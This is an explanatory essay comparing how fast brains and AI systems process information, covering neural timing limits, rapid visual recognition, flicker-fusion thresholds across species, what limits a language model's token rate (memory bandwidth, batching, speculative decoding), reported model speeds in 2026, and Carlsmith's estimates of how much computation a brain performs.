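
Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, give the examples of naming a picture and deciding whether a sound is an English noun. People do either in about half a second, with neurons that need a few milliseconds per operation. At 5 milliseconds each, the number of operations that can follow one another is:

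500 ms ÷ 5 ms = 100 steps

The best AI programs of the 1980s needed millions of steps for such tasks and were much less general. In a conventional computer, a processor fetches instructions from a passive memory and carries them out in turn. Feldman (1986) concluded in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* that a brain organized this way would be too slow by many orders of magnitude.

The same timing limits how much information one neuron can send another. Feldman and colleagues estimated the limit at a few bits per message, which is too little to transmit a complex idea. They inferred that much of the brain's knowledge must lie in the pattern of connections, which gives connectionism its name.

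The brain also can't replace every sequence of steps with more neurons working in parallel. About a million fibres come from each eye. A network with a separate neuron for the line between every pair of points would need about a million times a million neurons, or 10^12, which is more than the roughly 10^11 in the brain. So a theory of vision has to explain how the brain sees in about a hundred steps with a limited number of neurons.

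Critics accepted the arithmetic but thought it proved less than connectionists claimed. In a reply quoted by Chater and Oaksford, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who defended the view that thought works by manipulating symbols according to rules, said the constraint refutes only the "absurd" idea that brains run such rules the way electronic computers do. A course page from the University of Hong Kong adds that the number of steps depends on what counts as a step. Pressing "print" is one action for the user, but the computer must then print every letter. The page also points out that a system that manipulates symbols needn't do everything one step at a time.

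These replies are right about what the argument leaves open, but the limit on sequences of neural operations still holds. Later AI also made it more plausible that such short sequences are enough. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that Zheng and Meister compare with the brain, labels a photograph in eight layers, each of which does a great many operations in parallel.

The limit applies only to quick tasks. In five minutes, a chess player has time for about 60,000 steps of 5 milliseconds each. Nobody knows how many of these steps the player uses, or how many separate judgements they make up.

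### Recognizing an animal in 150 milliseconds

Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, measured one such judgement more directly. They showed people photographs of complex natural scenes for 20 milliseconds each and asked them to respond only if a photograph contained an animal. The participants had never seen the photographs before, so they couldn't have remembered the answers.

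Participants were right 94% of the time, and their median reaction time was 445 milliseconds. Reaction time includes choosing and making the movement, so the researchers also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. Averaged over many trials, the signals for photographs with and without animals began to differ sharply about 150 milliseconds after the photographs appeared. The brain must begin to tell the two kinds of photograph apart before it can respond to them differently, so Thorpe and colleagues concluded that the visual processing takes less than 150 milliseconds.

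The figure is an upper limit, and other experiments suggest that the processing can be quicker. People respond faster with their eyes than with their hands, and can begin to look towards an animal in as little as 120 milliseconds. Simple differences between the pictures, such as brightness, didn't explain those responses. According to the neuroscientist VanRullen, object-selective neurons in monkeys respond in about 100 milliseconds or less, compared with 150 to 170 for the corresponding signals in humans. In *Fast ventral stream neural activity enables rapid visual categorization*, researchers recorded directly from intermediate areas of monkeys' visual cortex. These areas responded within 50 to 70 milliseconds, and most recording sites began to distinguish between images 20 to 30 milliseconds later.

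Each stage has little time to process the signal, which has to pass through the retina, a relay deep in the brain and several areas of the cortex, most of which contain more than one layer of synapses. If a stage has 10 milliseconds and its neurons fire at 100 spikes per second, each neuron has time for about one spike before the next stage must start to respond. The next stage therefore has to rely on which neurons in a large group fire, or which fire first, rather than on how often one neuron fires.

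Many researchers concluded that the fastest recognition relies on a single forward sweep, with little time for later areas to send signals back to earlier ones. Feedback between neighbouring neurons is harder to exclude, because neurons interact continuously rather than in fixed time steps.

*The time course of visual processing* tested how quickly the brain collects the information it needs. Researchers followed each photograph with a second image, called a mask, which disrupts processing of the first. Accuracy rose steeply with a longer delay before the mask, then levelled off at 40 to 60 milliseconds. The full process takes longer because the signal passes through many stages, just as a car takes hours to move along an assembly line even if each station needs only a minute.

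Practice doesn't seem to speed up visual categorization. In *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001) trained people on a set of photographs for three weeks, but the participants categorized new scenes just as fast as the familiar ones. The researchers inferred that the number of processing stages can't be reduced.

Seeing something consciously may take longer than categorizing it. In *What’s taking so long for conscious vision?*, Balsdon and Jovanovic respond to a proposal that conscious vision takes at least 400 milliseconds. They agree that combining features the brain processes at different speeds could cause a delay, but doubt there is a strict minimum because the processing times are so flexible. A person supervising a machine will usually take longer to understand a scene than to detect an animal in it.

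### Flicker and the speed of perception

A flashing light looks steady above a certain frequency, called the critical flicker fusion frequency. This frequency measures how finely a visual system can separate changes in time. For people it is about 60 Hz, or one cycle every 17 milliseconds. Cones respond well only to changes up to about 20 Hz, but a bright, strong flicker remains visible well beyond that.

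Researchers can measure the fastest flicker an animal detects by training it to choose between flickering and steady lights, or by recording the electrical response of its retina. This threshold rises with brightness, so a fair comparison uses the highest value each animal reaches.

Healy, McNally and colleagues (2013), in *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information*, gathered published thresholds for 34 vertebrate species. They expected small animals and those with high metabolic rates to have faster vision, since these animals can manoeuvre quickly enough to make use of it. A selection of their data shows how widely the thresholds vary:

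| Species | Body mass | Threshold (Hz) |
|---|---|---|
| European eel | 71 g | 14 |
| Leatherback turtle | 354 kg | 15 |
| Rat | 237 g | 39 |
| Cat | 3.1 kg | 55 |
| Human | 67 kg | 60 |
| American red squirrel | 215 g | 60 |
| Dog | 13.9 kg | 80 |
| Rhesus macaque | 7.7 kg | 95 |
| Pigeon | 315 g | 100 |
| Golden-mantled ground squirrel | 216 g | 120 |

They then fitted a statistical model that allowed for shared ancestry between species. With the threshold F in hertz, it is:

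F = 118.6 − 0.0002M + 13.2 log10 q − 41.1L

M is body mass in grams and q is resting metabolic rate in watts per gram. L is 1 for animals active in dim light and 0 for the rest. For a human, the model predicts 118.6 − 13.4 − 38.7, or about 66 Hz, close to the measured 60 Hz.

The model explains 79% of the variation between species, and both predicted effects appeared. Living in dim light also lowers the threshold by 41 Hz, as much as an extra 200 kilograms of body mass or a metabolic rate about a thousand times lower. This is probably because eyes in dim light have to collect light for longer, which blurs rapid changes, as a slow shutter does in a camera.

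The direct effect of mass comes mostly from very large animals. An extra 10 kilograms lowers the threshold by only 2 Hz, so mass makes almost no direct difference between a mouse-sized animal and a cat-sized one. Seven of the 34 species weigh more than 40 kilograms, and all of them except humans live in the sea. Small animals also tend to have higher metabolic rates, so size has an indirect effect too. Individual species can still differ greatly. The two squirrels in the table weigh the same and are both active in daylight, but the one with the lower metabolic rate has twice the threshold of the other.

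The quality of the measurements also varies. Healy and colleagues judged that the methods behind 20 of the 34 thresholds might have missed the true maximum, but their main result held when they allowed for this.

Later work supports a link between flicker thresholds and an animal's way of life but shows that the 2013 model can be far off. *Ultra-Rapid Vision in Birds* used a model based on it to predict thresholds of 95 to 97 Hz for blue tits and two species of flycatcher, but in experiments the birds could detect flicker at well over 100 Hz. Popular Science's *Time passes faster for smaller, quicker animals* reports that a broader analysis by Healy, covering animals from dragonflies to starfish, linked thresholds to how quickly a species' surroundings can change. A systematic review, *A flashing light may not be that flashy*, found values from 0.57 Hz in a snail to between 300 and 500 Hz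 in a beetle. The beetle figure came from a pit organ, and the researchers who measured it acknowledged that it was inaccurate. The review also found large gaps in the data, including for amphibians and arachnids.

### Why faster flicker vision isn't faster thought

A flicker test shows only whether an animal can distinguish a flashing light from a steady one, not how long a second feels to the animal. Popular accounts often use flicker results to infer how animals experience time. Scientific American's *Small Animals Live in a Slow-Motion World* says that time seems to pass more slowly for lighter animals with faster metabolisms. Healy and colleagues do cite evidence that people's sense of passing time is related to how finely they resolve fast motion.

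Flicker-fusion thresholds are even weaker evidence about the speed of thought. Many of them come from electrical recordings of the retina, before the signal has reached the brain. Some animals can raise their thresholds by warming their eyes. Swordfish, for example, have tissue that heats their eyes and lets them follow faster changes. A 60 Hz threshold also doesn't mean that a person perceives the world in 60 separate frames a second or can make 60 decisions in that time. Even a 190-millisecond reaction lasts about 11 cycles at that frequency.

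Macaques have a higher flicker threshold than humans and react faster. In very similar picture-sorting tasks, their earliest correct responses come at about 180 milliseconds, compared with about 280 for humans. Signals travel shorter distances in a macaque's smaller body, which may explain part of the difference. But sorting a picture takes a single quick judgement, so this lead doesn't show that macaques can solve long problems, or solve them faster than humans.

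## How fast do AI models produce their output?

Language models also need many steps in a row to produce output. Most large models run on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips with thousands of arithmetic units that work in parallel. A GPU's clock completes a cycle in about a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), but a large model typically takes between 1 and 25 milliseconds to write one token, or roughly 1 million to 25 million cycles.

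### From clock cycle to token

Ege Erdil explained most of this gap in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, using measurements of the A100, a GPU that NVIDIA released in 2020. An arithmetic unit can't start until its numbers arrive. On the A100, fetching them takes about 30 cycles from the L1 cache, the nearest store of memory, and 200 to 350 cycles from the L2 cache, which is larger and farther away.

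Most of a model's work is matrix multiplication. The model represents text as lists of numbers, and each of its layers (stages of processing) multiplies such a list by a large grid of parameters, the numbers that the model learned in training. A layer that turns 10,000 numbers into 10,000 new ones has a grid of 100 million parameters, and each parameter needs a multiplication. The chip does many of these at once, but it also has to set up the job, fetch the data and add up the results. Because of these delays, the A100 needs at least 4.5 microseconds for any matrix multiplication, however small. It gets close to its advertised FLOP/s only on matrix multiplications large enough to keep most of its arithmetic units busy, which take about 100 microseconds each.

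The layers have to run in order, because each needs the result of the one before. Erdil assumed a model with about 100 layers and at least two successive multiplications in each:

100 microseconds × 200 multiplications = 20 milliseconds per token

At that rate, the model writes 50 tokens a second. In clock cycles, the steps compare as follows:

| Step on an A100 | Time | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|
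| One clock cycle | 0.7 nanoseconds | 1 |
| Fetching data from the L1 cache | 21 nanoseconds | 30 |
| Fetching data from the L2 cache | 140 to 250 nanoseconds | 200 to 350 |
| Smallest matrix multiplication | 4.5 microseconds | 6,300 |
| Matrix multiplication that uses the chip well | 100 microseconds | 140,000 |
| One token | 20 milliseconds | 28 million |

The chip produces these 50 tokens one after another for one user. In the 20 milliseconds each token takes, it can also produce the next token for many other users.

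Erdil's figure is an estimate for the hardware of its time, and it depends on the chip being well used. One user's next token needs far too little arithmetic to fill a GPU for 100 microseconds. If every multiplication took the minimum of 4.5 microseconds, 200 of them would take 0.9 milliseconds, and the model could write about 1,100 tokens a second for that user. Most of the arithmetic units would be idle most of the time. But with a large model, another delay would keep the chip well below that speed.

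### Moving the parameters

A large model's parameters don't fit in a GPU's caches, so they are stored in separate memory chips beside the processor, and the processor has to read them again for every token. For this reason, Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, calls fast inference (running a trained model quickly) "a data movement problem". Er's employer, Cerebras, sells chips designed to avoid the problem, but the claim is easy to check with a calculation.

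A chip's memory bandwidth is the amount of data it can read from memory per second. Dividing it by the amount of data each token requires gives an upper limit on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A model with 175 billion parameters, the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, has to read 350 gigabytes for each token if each parameter takes two bytes. An A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory reads about 2 terabytes a second, so eight of them read about 16. Reading 350 gigabytes then takes about 22 milliseconds, which limits the model to about 46 tokens a second. This is close to Erdil's 50, though partly by luck, since a different number of chips would give a different limit. Eight of NVIDIA's more recent Blackwell chips, which read about 8 terabytes a second each, would raise the limit to about 180 tokens a second.

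Real systems run below this limit because they also have to read a stored record of the conversation so far, which grows with every token, and because the chips have to exchange results with each other. FLOP/s is therefore a poor guide to how fast a chip will run a model. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips for inference on their memory and the communication between them, as well as on FLOP/s.

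### Many users at once

A chip's arithmetic units are mostly idle while it reads parameters. Suppose a model has 16 billion one-byte parameters and runs on a single chip that reads 8 terabytes a second. Reading the parameters takes 2 milliseconds. Each token requires about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 32 billion operations. A chip capable of 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s finishes those in 8 microseconds, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

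The remedy is batching, which means processing many users' requests together so that the chip loads the parameters once for all of them. Batching would cost users almost nothing if the parameters were all the chip had to read. But each user also has a separate conversation record. If each record takes up a quarter of a gigabyte, the limits look like this:

| Users in the batch | Data read per step | Time per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
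|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.25 GB | 2 ms | 490 | 490 |
| 16 | 20 GB | 2.5 ms | 400 | 6,400 |
| 128 | 48 GB | 6 ms | 167 | 21,300 |
| 512 | 144 GB | 18 ms | 56 | 28,400 |

Increasing the batch size from one user to 16 multiplies total output by 13 and reduces each user's speed by less than a fifth. Increasing it from 128 to 512 raises total output by only a third and reduces each user's speed by two thirds. The best batch size depends on whether the company running the model cares more about cost per token or speed for each user.

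Companies that optimize inference plot this trade-off as a curve, with output per GPU on one axis and speed per user on the other. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) plots this curve for the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with 1 to 1,024 AI agents using the system at once. It compares doubleAI's software with vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, on the same Blackwell chips. doubleAI's software reached three times vLLM's peak output, and with more than a hundred simultaneous sessions, each user got tokens twice as fast. It also beat every comparable published result from a newer generation of NVIDIA hardware. doubleAI was testing its own product, but the results illustrate how much a model's speed depends on software.

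The trade-off also affects prices. In February 2026, Anthropic began offering Claude Opus 4.6 at 2.5 times the usual speed for six times the usual price, according to the programmer Simon Willison. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* describes a similar service, which runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 2.5 times faster than standard. Using smaller batches is one way to provide such a service, and it would explain the higher price, because each chip then produces fewer tokens to sell.

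### How engineers have raised the speed

Because memory limits speed, engineers can make a model faster for one user by reducing the data each token needs, reading the data faster, or producing more than one token each time the data is read.

Sparse models read less data per token. Their layers contain many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. This design is called a mixture of experts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion per token, according to EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026). At one byte per parameter and 8 terabytes a second, reading all 552 billion would limit it to about 14 tokens a second. Reading 16 billion raises the limit to 500. Sparse models gain less from batching, however, because different users' tokens need different experts,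 and the chip has to load every expert needed.

Storing each parameter in fewer bits has a similar effect. In June 2026, the Chinese company Xiaomi announced a version of its trillion-parameter model that generates more than 1,000 tokens a second on one server with eight ordinary GPUs. Xiaomi MiMo's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) reports that storing the whole model in four bits per parameter made its reasoning and coding worse. The engineers therefore used four bits only for the experts, which contain most of the parameters and are least affected by rounding. They also trained the model with this rounding, and its test results stayed about the same.

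Splitting a model across eight chips cuts the time needed to read its parameters to an eighth, because each chip reads only its share. But the chips must combine their results before the next layer can start. This communication takes up a larger share of the time as the number of chips grows, so doubling the number of chips less than doubles the speed.

Another option is to keep the parameters on the processor itself. Manufacturers normally cut a disc of silicon, called a wafer, into many chips, but Cerebras turns a whole wafer into one. Willison notes that this chip is 57 times the size of NVIDIA's H100 and has 900,000 processing cores and 44 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters at four bits each takes up 500 gigabytes, so it needs at least 12 wafers. Each wafer stores a group of layers, and a token passes from one wafer to the next. Different users' tokens can be on different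 wafers at the same time, which keeps all the wafers busy, but each token still has to go through every layer in turn.

### Guessing ahead

Speculative decoding applies the idea of batching to a single user, getting several tokens from one reading of the parameters. A small, fast draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model then checks them all at once. The predicted tokens supply the text that each later position depends on, so the large model can calculate its own probabilities for every position in parallel. Checking five positions takes hardly longer than generating one token because most of the time is spent loading the parameters.

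The check can leave the quality of the output unchanged. The system always accepts a guess if the large model gives it at least as high a probability as the draft model did. If the draft model gave the guess a probability of 50% and the large model gives it 40%, the system accepts it 40/50, or 80%, of the time. At the first rejection, the system discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement from the large model's probabilities, adjusted to make up for the tokens the draft model guesses too often. Each token then has the same probability of appearing as it would if the large model generated the text alone.

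The gain depends on how often the guesses are right. If the draft model makes k guesses and each has a chance a of being accepted, the average number of tokens per check is:

1 + a + a² + … + a^k

The first term is the token that the large model supplies with each check. With four guesses, a check yields an average of 3.4 tokens if the acceptance rate is 80%, and 1.9 if it is 50%. At the 80% rate, a model that takes 20 milliseconds per check would go from 50 tokens a second to nearly 170, before accounting for drafting time. Output is faster for predictable passages because more of the guesses are correct.

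A more accurate draft model takes longer to predict tokens. Xiaomi reduces this delay with a draft model that predicts a whole block of tokens in one pass instead of one by one.

Diffusion models for text extend the same idea to the whole answer. According to a comment that Willison quotes, the model starts with a page of blanks, proposes a token for every blank at once and keeps perhaps a tenth of them. It then repeats this with those tokens in place. Ten passes could fill a page of 500 tokens, while an ordinary model without a draft model would need 500 passes. In June 2026, Willison tried Google's DiffusionGemma, which returned 2,409 tokens in 4.4 seconds, or about 550 a second.

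### A chip for one model

The Canadian company Taalas has gone further than anyone else in adapting hardware to a model. Its first product is a chip whose circuits implement only one model, Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in July 2024. Willison reported in February 2026 that the chip runs at 17,000 tokens a second, so fast that the text seems to appear all at once.

Better hardware can make the same model run much faster. Cerebras ran Llama 3.1 8B at 1,800 tokens a second in August 2024, and Taalas ran it more than nine times faster 18 months later. But Taalas stores the parameters in three and six bits, which may make the answers worse. The model is also small, less than a hundredth the size of the largest open models of 2026. A chip built for one model can't run a better one, and designing and manufacturing a new chip takes time. Llama 3.1 8B was already 19 months old when Taalas announced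 its chip.

Even this chip takes about 59 microseconds per token, or 59,000 times as long as a one-nanosecond clock cycle. The dispute over clock rates is partly about how much the remaining gap matters.

### Speeds in 2026

The table lists rates for one user or one session. The conversion to words per minute is based on the typist's page from earlier, which had 480 words and about 500 tokens.

| Model | Hardware | Date | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Reported by |
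|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | not published | from September 2026 | 39 to 54 | 2,200 to 3,100 | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | Cerebras wafers | August 2026 | up to 750 | 43,000 | OpenAI |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | NVIDIA GB300 rack | November 2026 | 848 | 49,000 | EconoTimes |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed | eight GPUs | June 2026 | 1,000 to 1,200 | 58,000 to 69,000 | Xiaomi MiMo |
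| Llama 3.1 8B | Taalas chip | February 2026 | 17,000 | 980,000 | Willison |

Another trillion-parameter model, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot, ran at 981 tokens a second on Cerebras wafers in May 2026. That was 6.7 times the speed of the fastest GPU-based service for the same model and 23 times the median, so the fastest GPU-based service ran at about 146 tokens a second and the median was about 43. Artificial Analysis measured Kimi's speed, and Kyung-min Hong reported it in the Korean outlet DigitalToday.

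OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra in an Ultrafast mode by October 2026, this time on GPUs. Harris (2026) reports in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that this mode runs at up to eight times the standard speed on Blackwell chips. At eight times the standard rates in the table, Astra would produce roughly 310 to 430 tokens a second. OpenAI used its own models to improve the software that runs Astra on these chips.

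Companies' own figures tend to be maximums, as the phrase "up to" suggests, and rates can change quickly. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 848 tokens a second a month after a test on the same rack recorded 596. A separate test using software from Together AI reached 1,205.

All these models write much faster than a narrator speaks (160 words a minute) or an average person reads (238). Astra's standard rate is about 9 to 13 times that reading speed, and Sol's Ultrafast mode is about 180 times as fast. These multiples assume nearly one word per token. On the same assumption, 50 tokens a second is about 12 times reading speed, though Erdil described it as "not too far from human reading speed". Elsewhere, Erdil uses a more cautious conversion of 50 tokens to 20 words, which would still make that rate five times reading speed.

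Models read text even faster than they write it, because the whole document is available from the start and they can process large parts of it in parallel.

Erdil's estimate still fits the standard speeds of leading models surprisingly well, although it was based on a chip from 2020. Astra produces 39 to 54 tokens a second, and Er's comparison of Sol Ultrafast with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 implies about 68 for Fable 5. Companies have probably used much of the hardware improvement to run better models and serve more users per chip. More speed than this has little value for people who read answers as they appear, but it matters much more when a program uses the output or when the model writes a great deal that nobody reads.

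### Why a fast model can be slow to answer

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, it does so in ordinary tokens, and companies often hide most of them from the user. The model produces hidden tokens at the same speed as visible ones. Ignoring delays on the network, the time to a complete answer is roughly:

time to process the input + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) ÷ tokens per second

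The 2.46-second wait in the earlier comparison with a typist was for Astra with its reasoning effort set to low. Artificial Analysis also measured a wait of 267 seconds before the first token of the final answer, presumably with the effort set much higher. The model wrote 39 tokens a second in that test, so if nearly all of the wait was reasoning, it wrote about 10,000 tokens, or some 20 pages, before it began to answer. A 500-token answer would then take another 13 seconds.

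The model takes 280 seconds in total to deliver its 480 words, or about 103 words a minute. That is slower than a narrator speaks and slower than the advanced typist, who copies the same page in 240 seconds. But the typist only copies, while the model spends most of its time solving a problem that might take a person hours.

The test of Kimi K2.6 shows the same effect on much faster hardware. Running on Cerebras wafers, the model took 5.6 seconds to finish a 500-token answer to a 10,000-token input. At 981 tokens a second, writing the answer takes only about half a second, so processing the input and reasoning probably took most of the rest. The same request took 163.7 seconds on Moonshot's own service.

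Companies can shorten the wait by making models write faster or by training them to reason in fewer tokens. Astra's 267 seconds would shrink to about 33 if it wrote eight times as fast, or if it needed only an eighth as many reasoning tokens at its ordinary speed. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the successors to these models do better on demanding tasks while writing fewer tokens. Companies can also use faster writing to fit in more reasoning. Xiaomi suggests having a model try dozens of solutions to a hard problem and check them against each other, which gives the user a better answer but may take just as long.

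## How much computation does a brain do?

Tokens per second measure how fast a model generates text, not how much computation each token takes. A small model and a large one can both generate 50 tokens a second, even if the large one does a hundred times as much arithmetic. Forecasters estimating when machines could match people have therefore often compared brains and computers in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s).

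The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made well-known forecasts of this kind, based on when computers would have as much power as a brain. Both recognized the objection that a powerful computer is useless without the right software. Modern AI systems get that software through training, which takes far more computation than running the finished system once. The image-recognition network ResNet-152 needs about 10^10 operations to classify a picture, but its training took about 10^19, a billion times as many.

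An estimate of the brain's computation can still show what hardware would be enough to match human performance, given the right software. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) investigated this for the foundation Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts in neuroscience and other fields.

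He compares the task to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by studying the only bridge that exists. The study might show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better design could need far fewer. And if the existing bridge is made of steel, no single number of bricks is "equivalent" to it. In the same way, he looked for an amount of computation that would be enough for any cognitive task a brain can do. He used four methods:

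| Method | How it works | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms | Count the signals between neurons and the operations needed to model each one | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Function | Find a program that does the job of one part of the brain, then scale up | 10^12 to 10^20 |
| Energy limit | Divide the brain's power by the least energy needed to erase a bit | at most about 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication | Estimate how much information moves between neurons, then compare with computers | 10^14 to 3 × 10^17 |

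### Counting signals at synapses

When a spike reaches a synapse, it raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. The simplest model treats this as one addition. The total is then:

operations per second = synapses × spikes per second × operations per spike

| Assumption | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
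| Operations per spike | 1 | 100 |
| Operations per second | 10^13 | 10^17 |

Many older estimates assumed that neurons fire around 100 times per second, a rate the brain doesn't have the energy to sustain. The high figure of 100 operations per spike allows for more complicated synapses. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar counts 40 operations for the rise and fade of a synapse's effect over about 20 milliseconds, and at least 10 more for learning.

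Of the three numbers in the formula, operations per spike moves the answer most, by a factor of 100. But the choice of when to count operations matters even more. Carlsmith counts them only when a spike arrives, whereas many brain simulations update every synapse at fixed intervals, such as once a millisecond. Even at one operation per update, that gives:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 1,000 updates per second = 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s

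This is 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as the same simple model needs if it calculates only when a spike arrives. Carlsmith's choice is reasonable for signalling, because a synapse of constant strength has no effect to calculate between spikes. It is less reliable for learning, because chemical changes inside a synapse may continue during that time.

A model of the brain also has to work out when each neuron fires. The brain has only about 10^11 neurons, but a program may have to check each of them many times between spikes. The cost depends on the model of the neuron:

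| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple function from artificial neural networks, every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model, which reproduces many firing patterns | 13,000 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which represents currents through the cell's membrane | 1.2 million | about 10^17 |
| Large artificial network that imitates a detailed simulation of a neuron | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 |

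Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model already contains more detail than is needed to match the brain's performance. If he is wrong, his whole range could be far too low.

### Is a neuron more than a sum of its inputs?

The simplest models treat a neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough. Real neurons receive most of their inputs on dendrites, branching fibres that can transform signals on the way to the cell body. The combined effect of two inputs on the same branch can differ from the sum of their separate effects, and dendrites can produce their own spikes. In one study of living animals, spikes were five to ten times as frequent in dendrites as in cell bodies.

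The last row of the table comes from Beniaguev and colleagues (2020), who trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one neuron from the cortex. Accurate predictions required a network with seven layers, but a single hidden layer was enough when they removed the effects of one type of receptor from the simulation. If every neuron in the brain required the seven-layer network, the total would be about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

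Carlsmith finds the result interesting but gives it little weight. The network had to predict both the neuron's voltage and its individual spikes very precisely, which may be more than the brain's work requires. Beniaguev and colleagues also thought that a much smaller network might do the same job. And predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer even though nobody can use the hurricane as one, so the difficulty of predicting something doesn't show how much useful computation it does.

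Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy and later co-founded Anthropic, suggested a reason why dendrites might add little. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. Adding them takes 1,000 operations, and deciding whether to fire takes perhaps 10 more, for a total of 1,010. Now divide the inputs among 10 branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and transforms the result:

10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 operations

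The last two terms are for adding up the branches and determining whether the neuron fires. The extra computation is only 11%. Because dendrites branch like a tree, they can't have more of these transformations than inputs, which limits the increase to a factor of about 11.

But this argument also depends on when operations are counted. It assumes that the simpler model already does an operation for every input at every time step. If the simpler model instead does operations only when spikes arrive, while the dendritic branches need updating every millisecond, dendrites could multiply the number of operations by 100 or even 1,000.

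How much computation learning adds is also very uncertain. A simple rule that strengthens or weakens a synapse based on the activity on either side of it takes perhaps 3 to 5 operations per update. The standard way to train artificial networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run them. Some of the brain's physical changes are also slow. In adult mice, only 3 to 5% of the small spines that carry many synapses appeared or disappeared over two weeks. However, simple rules tend to overwrite old memories with new ones, and a synapse that avoids this may need many more internal variables. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to Carlsmith that the brain may also learn by adjusting its ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through the membrane. The brain has far more ion channels than synapses.

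Chemical signals outside synapses probably add less computation. Neurons release neuropeptides, molecules that can change how whole groups of cells behave, but these spread slowly, and a neuron may need to fire several hundred times to release one packet. Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, also take part in signalling. There are about as many glia as neurons, but by one estimate each uses only 3% as much energy as a neuron. These signals can be essential to behaviour and still take little computation to model.

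Neuroscientists can't yet tell which of these details matter. Researchers have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm in a wide range of situations. Jonas and Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor used in early home computers. They could observe and change every part of it, but the methods didn't produce a useful description of how it processed information.

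### Simulating a brain and matching its performance

Someone who wants to copy a brain has to reproduce far more detail than someone who wants to match what it can do. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists estimates that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made in 2008 for emulating a human brain, which means running a model of its parts that behaves as the brain itself would. Participants at their workshop considered three levels of detail most plausible:

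| What the emulation represents | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Neurons, synapses and spikes | 10^18 |
| Electrical activity inside each neuron | 10^22 |
| Concentrations of chemicals inside the cells | 10^25 |

Even the lowest figure is 1,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. Much of that difference comes from updating synapses at every time step. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated 10^43 FLOP/s for simulating the random behaviour of individual molecules.

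Carlsmith uses a computer chip to show how much such figures can overestimate useful computation. NVIDIA's V100, a GPU from 2017, can do about 10^14 FLOP/s. It has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles a second, so someone who didn't understand the chip might count one operation per transistor per cycle and estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. That estimate is 200,000 times too high because each operation uses many transistors.

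Counting synapses could lead to the same mistake. Recordings suggest that about ten variables can describe much of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons, so a program might not need to represent each neuron separately. But a simpler model that leaves out something essential won't match the brain. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower estimates stronger overall.

### Scaling up from the eye

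If a program can do the same job as one part of the brain, its cost gives a way to estimate the whole without deciding which biological details matter. Moravec applied this idea to the retina. He assumed that it detects edges and motion, and knew from work on robot vision that each detection took a computer about 100 calculations. For each of the optic nerve's million fibres, he allowed ten detections per second:

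10^6 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10^9 calculations per second

The brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina, a ratio Moravec rounded up to 100,000. Multiplying the retina's estimated computation rate by 100,000 gives 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain. Scaling by the number of neurons or synapses instead of by weight gives estimates from 10^12 to 10^15.

The retina does more than Moravec assumed. For example, it can anticipate where a moving object will be and signal that an expected flash has failed to appear. Researchers have since trained artificial networks to predict the spikes that the retina sends to the brain. Carlsmith estimates that applying two such networks to the whole retina would take 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which implies 10^16 to 10^20 for the brain. The lowest and highest estimates based on the retina therefore differ by a factor of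 100 million. The networks may use much more computation than the task requires, because the researchers designed them to be accurate rather than small.

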